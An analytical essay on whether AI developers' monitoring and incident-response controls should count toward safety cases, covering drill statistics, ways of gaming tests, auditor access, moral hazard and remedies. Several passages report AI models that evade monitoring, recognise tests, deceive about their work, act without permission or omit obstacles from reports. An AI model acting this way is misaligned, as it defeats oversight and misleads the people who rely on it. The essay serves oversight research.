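| Fails less than 50% of the time | 5 | 8 |
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |

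No company will stage 59 shutdowns of a popular product, but five may be possible over a few years. Five successes in a row would be about enough for the draft rule for limited credit, which counts post-deployment controls as removing at most half of the remaining risk. The tenfold risk reduction that chemical plants can claim for an operator would need 29. One advantage of a low cap is that a developer can realistically gather the evidence for it. Each drill would still have to cover the whole sequence from the first sign of trouble to an effective stop.

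These numbers hold only if the test events are independent. Suppose the testers write 59 events from ten templates, and the monitor always treats events from the same template alike. They have effectively run ten tests, which support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 26%. Automated testers make it easy to run hundreds of attacks, and OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. But attacks by similar models may share the same ideas, so 299 of them could amount to far fewer independent tests.

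The planted events must also resemble real attacks. Suppose all 59 imitate clumsy attackers, but a fifth of real attackers are careful. If the monitor misses 5% of clumsy attackers and 50% of careful ones, it misses 14% overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%). The share of harm it misses is probably higher still, because careful attackers are more likely to succeed.

A developer could also repeat the test until the monitor passes. A monitor with a 5% miss rate has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 events in one batch, but over 20 batches it has about a 63% chance of at least one perfect result. Registering each batch with an outsider before it begins, and reporting every result, would prevent this.

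### A quiet year proves little

An incident record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, so a poor monitor produces a cleaner record than a good one. A clean record therefore can't replace these tests, though developers may be tempted to rely on it.

Suppose a developer expects about two serious attempts a year and thinks its monitor is equally likely to be good, catching 90% of them, or poor, catching 10%. The chance of a year with no detections is about 17% with a good monitor and about 82% with a poor one. After such a year, the developer should raise its estimate that the monitor is poor from 50% to about 83%. If the developer has no idea how many attempts to expect, the lack of detections might only mean that nobody tried, so it still isn't evidence that the monitor works.

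Hugging Face announced that it had been breached before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has since called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they illustrate how much the number of incidents found can depend on who is looking. A developer also should not lose credit simply for detecting more incidents, since that would reward it for looking less carefully.

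### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes detailed checks for safety cases, though only for training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models.

The guidelines try to build disagreement into the process, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team writes a dissent report identifying flaws and giving a separate view of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check that the case is valid. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company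 should immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines call for monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

The guidelines don't extend beyond training, so a developer can't cite them as a standard for monitoring customers, although some parts would transfer easily. A dissent report would be just as useful for a release decision, and an unanswered alert about one customer could trigger the suspension of that customer's account instead of the whole service. The focus on known kinds of misbehaviour is a weakness because a team can score well on those and still miss a new kind, which is a reason to let outsiders choose at least some of the planted events.

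### What outsiders found in the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, checked how much proof developers promise for their controls. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. One criterion asks for proof that "deployment measures", meaning safeguards against misuse, are sufficient. The highest score was 25%, which six developers shared:

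| Developer | Overall score | Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | Proof that deployment measures suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | Below 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | Below 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | Below 25% |
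| Magic | 11% | 8% | Below 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | Below 25% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | Below 25% |

On SaferAI's scale, a score of 25% means that a developer's framework partially addresses the criterion, with few details. It doesn't measure how often the safeguards work. The six developers received this score for different reasons. Anthropic and Meta promised to stress-test their safeguards, though Meta promised this only for models it wasn't considering for outside release. OpenAI listed possible tests without committing to them, and Google DeepMind described an internal review. Amazon and Microsoft promised to re-run their evaluations with the safeguards on.

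One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They read only the frameworks, so evidence in other documents, such as Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards, didn't count. The scores therefore describe what companies had promised to prove, and a company may do better or worse in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

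The assessment also found that no developer scored above 10% on setting a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without a threshold, test results can't settle whether to release a model. Only OpenAI and G42 described any process for outsiders to verify their deployment measures, and both left it optional. All 12 developers scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. More encouragingly, NVIDIA committed to regular drills to stress-test its emergency plans.

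### Ways to pass without being safe

A developer could pass a badly designed test without making its model any safer. Some of the problems below appear in published documents, while others are only possible:

| Form of gaming | Documented or only possible? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing drills, so that staff can prepare | Only possible | An outside body picks the date and tells very few people |
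| Using an easy test set | Only possible as a deliberate tactic | Outsiders write the events, keep them secret and replace them after use |
| Starting the response clock at the alert | Documented as a way of reporting, with no evidence of intent to mislead | Start at the first planted action and stop when the attack no longer works |
| Writing triggers too vague to fire | Documented in frameworks, though not as a deliberate tactic | Set numbers, a named decision-maker and a default action |
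| Counting one control twice | Only possible | Switch off one layer in a test copy and see whether the other still notices |
| Weakening controls after approval | Documented for written commitments, only possible for controls in use | Log every change, repeat the tests and let the credit lapse |

A developer can run an easy test without meaning to mislead anyone. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach, for example, was a sensible way to check a repair, but it can't show how many new attacks the monitors would miss.

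Response times raise a similar problem because they depend on when timing starts. OpenAI states the starting points for both its half-hour alert target and Control Room's 35 seconds, so a safety case would mislead reviewers only if it presented either figure as the full response time.

Vague triggers are common. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which would let it keep almost any system running. An auditor can easily test such wording by giving several managers the same ten written scenarios and asking each manager separately which ones require withdrawal. If their answers differ widely, the trigger is too vague to receive credit.

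The evidence of weakening is about companies' written policies. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, though this doesn't show that xAI removed them for that reason. SaferAI complains more broadly that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a justified revision from a weaker commitment.

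There seems to be no comparable public case of a company passing a test of its monitoring and then quietly cutting the team or loosening the settings. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, for the same reason that a year without known incidents is weak evidence of safety.

Models can make test results less reliable by recognising tests or becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI therefore asks developers in its training guidelines to track whether models recognise tests, and says that before deployment it evaluates how hard models are to monitor.

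### What an auditor would need to see

An outside auditor could check most of these remedies, but would need more than a summary of the results:

- a list of every planted event, repair exercise and drill, including failures and unfinished ones
- the original logs, with times, in a form that the company can't alter
- the monitors' settings and staffing levels, with a history of changes
- real alerts that staff dismissed, and their reasons
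- contracts with cloud hosts, and the results of any joint drills

The dismissed alerts may be the most revealing item. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the cybersecurity test continue. A list of successful detections would not have included that decision. To understand a case like this, an auditor would have to read staff messages and talk to the people involved.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its first programme of "embedded assessors". All four organisations study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the task, they can receive model versions from different stages of training, source code and details of monitoring systems. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work against the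 company.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

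For outside evaluators, time matters as much as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. METR has said that outside evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

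Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Customers' conversations are private, source code is valuable, and publishing what the monitors look for would help attackers. Each additional person with access to a company's systems also adds an account that a thief could exploit. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

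The security objection is a strong reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to keep them from a few vetted people working on the company's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment and a way to resolve disputes. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers need not share every detail with everyone. It suggests they show the full justification to relevant outsiders and possibly publish a redacted version.

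A company could use redaction to remove findings that embarrass it. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, address part of this risk. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than any of the 12 frameworks promised, though an auditor who learns from an employee that a drill was rigged might still struggle to report it.

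The initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't test whether OpenAI's staff would catch a customer with a weapons project. Planted events would be a good first test of that for an auditor. The accounts and conversations belong to the testers, so the results can be shared without exposing real customers' data. The company can also publish the number of events, the miss rate and the slowest response times without revealing how its monitors work.

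## Whether counting them lowers the standard before release

A developer can run honest drills, publish every result and still do less work before release because it trusts its response team. Economists call this moral hazard, which means people take more risk or less care when they expect a later protection to limit the loss. Unlike gaming a test, it doesn't require deception. An engineer who thinks a filter needs another month of work may agree to release it now because the response team can deal with whatever gets through. That decision might be right, and an auditor would find nothing dishonest in the records.

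### When the trade raises the risk

A developer can justifiably replace some of its preventive blocking with a response that removes just as much risk, because total risk stays the same. If the response removes less risk than the blocking did, total risk rises and the substitution is harmful.

Suppose an unprotected model carries 100 units of risk and the limit is 1, which is stricter than in the opening decision. If only prevention counts, the refusals and filter have to remove 99% of the risk. If the safety case also credits the response team with removing 90% of what remains, the refusals and filter have to remove only 90%, leaving 10 units that the team is expected to reduce to 1. But if the team removes only half of those 10 units, the actual risk is 5, five times the limit.

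| Rule and quality of the team | Left after prevention | Team really removes | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, no team | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 90% credit, team as good as claimed | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 90% credit, team worse than claimed | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| No credit, same weak team required anyway | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The last row shows the earlier option of requiring a control without crediting it, which here leaves a tenth of the risk that remains when the control is credited. Crediting the control removes that safety margin even if the team is as good as claimed, though this matters only to someone who doubts that a risk of 1 is acceptable.

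For a developer that does only as much prevention as the rule demands, the general formula is:

actual risk = limit × (1 − true reduction) / (1 − credited reduction)

The same error therefore puts the risk further above the limit when the credit is high. If a team is credited with removing 90% of the risk but removes only 80%, the remaining risk is twice the limit. If it is credited with 50% but removes only 40%, the remaining risk is 1.2 times the limit.

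Honest errors don't necessarily cancel out, either. Suppose three developers each have 4 units of risk left after prevention, and each has a team that would remove 70% of it, leaving an actual risk of 1.2. They estimate the reduction at 50%, 70% and 90%, so they are correct on average. Only the developer with the 90% estimate thinks it has met the limit, so only that developer releases its model. Its safety case reports a risk of 0.4, a third of the actual risk.

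### How safety work can lead to riskier releases

*Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post by Philip Trammell, distinguishes two ways a company might respond when other people make its technology safer. It might do less safety work of its own, which economists call crowding out, or it might deploy something more dangerous, which is risk compensation. A company's own response team could have either effect, leading the company to accept a weaker filter or release a more capable model.

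Trammell's basic model covers only risk compensation. A lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after seeing how much safety work, S, others have done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k measures how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k set to 1, the model gives these results:

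| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |

More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here, because the lab uses it to deploy systems it would otherwise consider too dangerous. The effect reverses once the lab has little more to gain from extra capability. Trammell gives the example of aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because reckless flying offers passengers very little.

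This model has no outside limit on risk. If a regulator enforced a limit and everyone measured risk correctly, a lab could take more risk in response to better monitoring only until it reached the limit. The effect is therefore most worrying when the limit is loose or the risk estimate is wrong. Trammell shows that when a lab misjudges the risk, the effect can become stronger, become weaker or stay the same, depending on how the lab misjudges it.

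A reader of the post objected that AI labs weren't holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to relax. Trammell largely agreed but thought this could well change. It probably has begun to change, since OpenAI paused training and withheld a model in 2026. A company that holds back for safety reasons could relax that restraint if it came to trust its monitors.

### What drivers did with safer cars

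In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether drivers had offset the benefits of US safety rules from the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the rules required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

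Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other factors, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He found some evidence of fewer deaths among car occupants, but more among pedestrians, and more non-fatal accidents, as you would expect if drivers took less care because they felt safer.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed to other studies in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the devices seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer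 data and found little or no offsetting. For ordinary driving, then, a partial offset looks quite possible but a complete one unlikely. Trammell adds that a slow change in habits would be easy to miss, since drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer.

The evidence from motor racing is closer to Peltzman's result. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Trammell reports that the evidence from NASCAR, an American racing series, is also especially strong. He suspects this is because driving slightly faster greatly improves a racer's chance of winning but saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes.

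AI developers are probably more like racers than commuters, because a model released a month early can win customers from a rival. The Formula One study also found a larger change in drivers' behavior when it looked only at changes in their chance of dying *once an accident had happened*. A response team similarly limits the damage after a safeguard fails, which is a reason to worry more about giving credit for response teams than about better filters.

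The comparison with driving has limits. Racers risk their own lives, whereas most of the people an AI disaster would harm don't work for the developer. Developers are more like Peltzman's drivers, who endangered pedestrians. A rule that credits monitoring also explicitly allows a developer to do less prevention, whereas nobody gives drivers permission to speed because they wear seat belts. The driving studies can suggest whether developers would relax further than the rule allows, but not how much credit a rule should give.

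### Drugs approved before the final trials

Accelerated approval of drugs in the US is a closer parallel to a release that depends on later checks. It lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs that it will probably help, such as a change in a laboratory measurement. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial while patients are already taking the drug. If the trial doesn't confirm the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

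HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general, checked how often the trials were late. It covered approvals from the start of the programme in 1992 to the end of 2021, using the FDA's records as of May 2022:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 278 |
| Approvals with an incomplete confirmatory trial | 104 |
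| Of those 104, approvals with a trial past its original due date | 35 (34%) |
| Approvals with trials more than 5 years late | 4, the latest by nearly 12 years |
| Approvals withdrawn since 1992 | 13% of all 278 |
| Public spending in 2018–2021 on the drugs with overdue trials | More than $18 billion |

Many of the other incomplete trials were for recent approvals and weren't due yet. In a separate study reported by HCPLive, most confirmatory trials had missed their agreed dates, and the investigators wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". Half of the withdrawals came after January 2021, which suggests that withdrawal depends a lot on how much attention the programme gets.

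Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how the delays can add up. Its confirmatory trial finished in 2019, 64 months late, and did not confirm the benefit, according to BioPharma Dive. MedPath's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports that the FDA withdrew the drug's approval in April 2023. Patients could therefore get the drug for about nine years after the trial was due to finish, and almost half of that time came after the result.

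In 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug. The law also requires progress reports every six months, according to RAPS, and clarifies withdrawal procedures. It wasn't yet clear whether this would shorten the delays. In January 2025 the inspector general was still asking for better records of meetings between FDA staff and drug makers, AJMC (2025) reported.

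For AI, this record is good evidence that a company can fall behind on its obligations once its product is on the market, even with a regulator watching. It is weaker evidence of moral hazard, because the programme is designed to require less proof before approval, which can benefit patients with no other treatment. The figures don't show whether drug makers also became careless in ways the FDA hadn't agreed to.

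A developer can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than the FDA withdrew Makena. But an ineffective drug harms patients gradually, while a single misuse of a model could be catastrophic. Most developers also have no regulator like the FDA to set the deadline.

### What the AI record can and can't prove

Critics can point out that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Both companies appear to have lowered their standards while saying more about monitoring.

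Anthropic's stated reason for the change, however, was competition. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post by thezvi, quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. thezvi complains that the new policy has no gate a model must pass before release. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that Anthropic removed the gate because it trusted its response team.

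OpenAI also counted post-deployment controls before release. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed monitoring and enforcement among the mitigations it considered when scoring a model. At least on paper, monitoring planned for after release could therefore already help a model get under the "medium" ceiling in the company's first framework. OpenAI dropped that fixed ceiling two months later, which may have mattered more than any change in how it counted these controls.

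GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is perhaps a better example for the critics. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company also reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development. A company that relied on outer safeguards to make up for a weaker model might produce results like these. But OpenAI says it responded to the jailbreak problem by adjusting what the model refuses, which adds prevention. The model was also better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests, so OpenAI had less reason to rely on its monitors.

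Defenders of counting these controls can reply that OpenAI strengthened refusals and monitoring together before it released GPT-6 Astra, so monitoring did not obviously replace work on refusals. OpenAI also wrote that it wants future models to be aligned well enough that they never trigger its misalignment monitors. Risk compensation is still possible, because the model was also much more capable than its predecessor, and better safeguards may have made the company comfortable with releasing a more dangerous model.

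The defenders' best case is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

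OpenAI already had monitors that stopped unauthorised activity by GPT-6 Astra while customers were using it. It could have argued that the same monitors would catch the new model's bad behaviour, but apparently it didn't consider that argument good enough. If moral hazard were strong at OpenAI, one would expect it to have accepted the argument.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra could also have other explanations. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so skipping an update hurt the company less than having no new model would have. According to thezvi, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after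 a series of incidents with its agents. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

Neither side's examples can show that credit changed a company's behaviour, because nobody knows what the company would have done without it. Companies don't publish how much credit they give, so nobody can check whether prevention fell after the credit rose. There are also other possible causes, since rivalry changed, models became more capable and the Hugging Face breach happened at around the same time.

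Evidence of too little safety work doesn't show whether counting post-deployment controls lowers the standard before release either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research, and takes this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. But companies may underinvest because other people would suffer most of the harm, whether or not anyone counts the companies' monitoring after release.

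Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. For every release, developers could publish the risk they estimate would remain with prevention alone, along with the credit they gave to later controls. Outsiders could then see whether prevention got weaker as the credit grew. A regulator that capped the credit could compare releases before and after the cap.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

A rule could require a minimum level of prevention, regardless of how much credit a developer gets for post-deployment controls. In the example with a limit of 1, it might require refusals and filters to remove at least 98% of the risk. If the response team then achieved nothing, the risk would be 2 instead of 10. The cap of half in the draft rule for limited credit has the same effect, but it depends on the developer's risk estimate. A minimum based on a test, such as how many hours skilled testers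 need to find a universal jailbreak, would be harder to get wrong.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a reason for setting a minimum safety level at the early stage as well as the late one. In their model, one company builds a general AI system and chooses its safety level, then a second company adapts the system and can make it safer. The companies share revenue that grows with the final safety level, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

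If the law sets a weak minimum for the second company only, the first can do nothing and let the second make up the difference. Simple numbers show the effect. Let revenue be twice the final safety level, split equally, with each company's cost equal to the square of what it adds:

| Legal minimum | Safety the first company adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 on the final product only | 0 | 0.9 |
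| 0.5 for the first company, 0.9 on the final product | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 for the first company, 1.1 on the final product | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe than no rule would. The comparison with a developer is loose, because one company usually handles both prevention and response and pays for both. It fits better when someone else runs the later control, such as when a developer relies on a cloud host to ban attackers. It might also fit a company where one team builds the filter to a deadline and another handles the consequences.

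The objection to a minimum is that it would sometimes forbid a justified substitution. A developer with an excellent response team would still have to make its filter stricter, which would block more legitimate work. Companies might also treat the minimum as sufficient. A test that was hard to pass last year may now be easy to pass, even for a system that isn't safe against this year's attackers.

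Developers could get **credit only for controls already in operation**, much as the US drug reform lets the FDA insist that a trial has started before approval. A developer could claim credit for a monitoring team that already works on an earlier model, but not for one it planned to hire. This rule would exclude the least credible promises and have few drawbacks.

However, a team's record with one model may not carry over to the next, particularly if the new model is better at evading monitors. A new company would have no record from an earlier model. Both could start with a small release and earn credit as it grew, though a few vetted customers are unlikely to include the attackers the team has to catch. A control can also be in operation but ineffective, just as a trial can start on time but finish years late.

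A developer might agree that the model's dangerous functions switch off automatically whenever the monitoring stops working or the response team fails a drill. Suppose prevention leaves 10 units of risk a year and the response team cuts this to 1. If the team's systems fail for 30 days and the model stays fully available, the year's risk is about 1.74. If the dangerous functions switch off after one day and stay off until the repair, it's about 0.95. The developer also has a strong reason to keep the monitoring running, because it loses revenue while those functions are off.

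OpenAI does something similar for single tasks. When the misalignment monitor pauses GPT-6 Astra, the task stops for API customers, while users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. That review is sensible if the model has misunderstood its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful action.

Automatic restriction works only for failures that somebody can detect. A monitor that goes offline is easy to notice, but one that runs normally and misses half of all attackers looks like a good one between drills. That undetected weakness made the risk five times the limit in the opening calculation. False alarms would also cut off honest customers, which gives managers a reason to define failure as narrowly as they can.

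If a developer were liable for the harm its model caused, it would bear the cost of overestimating its response team, and wouldn't need a regulator to tell it how much credit to give that team. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the most capable models already pose risks that justify wider duties of care. It also argues that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure, which would encourage companies to keep the records outsiders need.

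But liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A company that could pay at most $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one. thezvi makes a similar distinction about accidents during AI training, where some expected damage may be acceptable if the company can easily pay for it and does, but not if the damage has no limit. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model made an attack possible, especially if the attacker used several. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but an insured developer would pay less for its own mistakes unless the insurer inspected its safeguards and charged more for weak ones.
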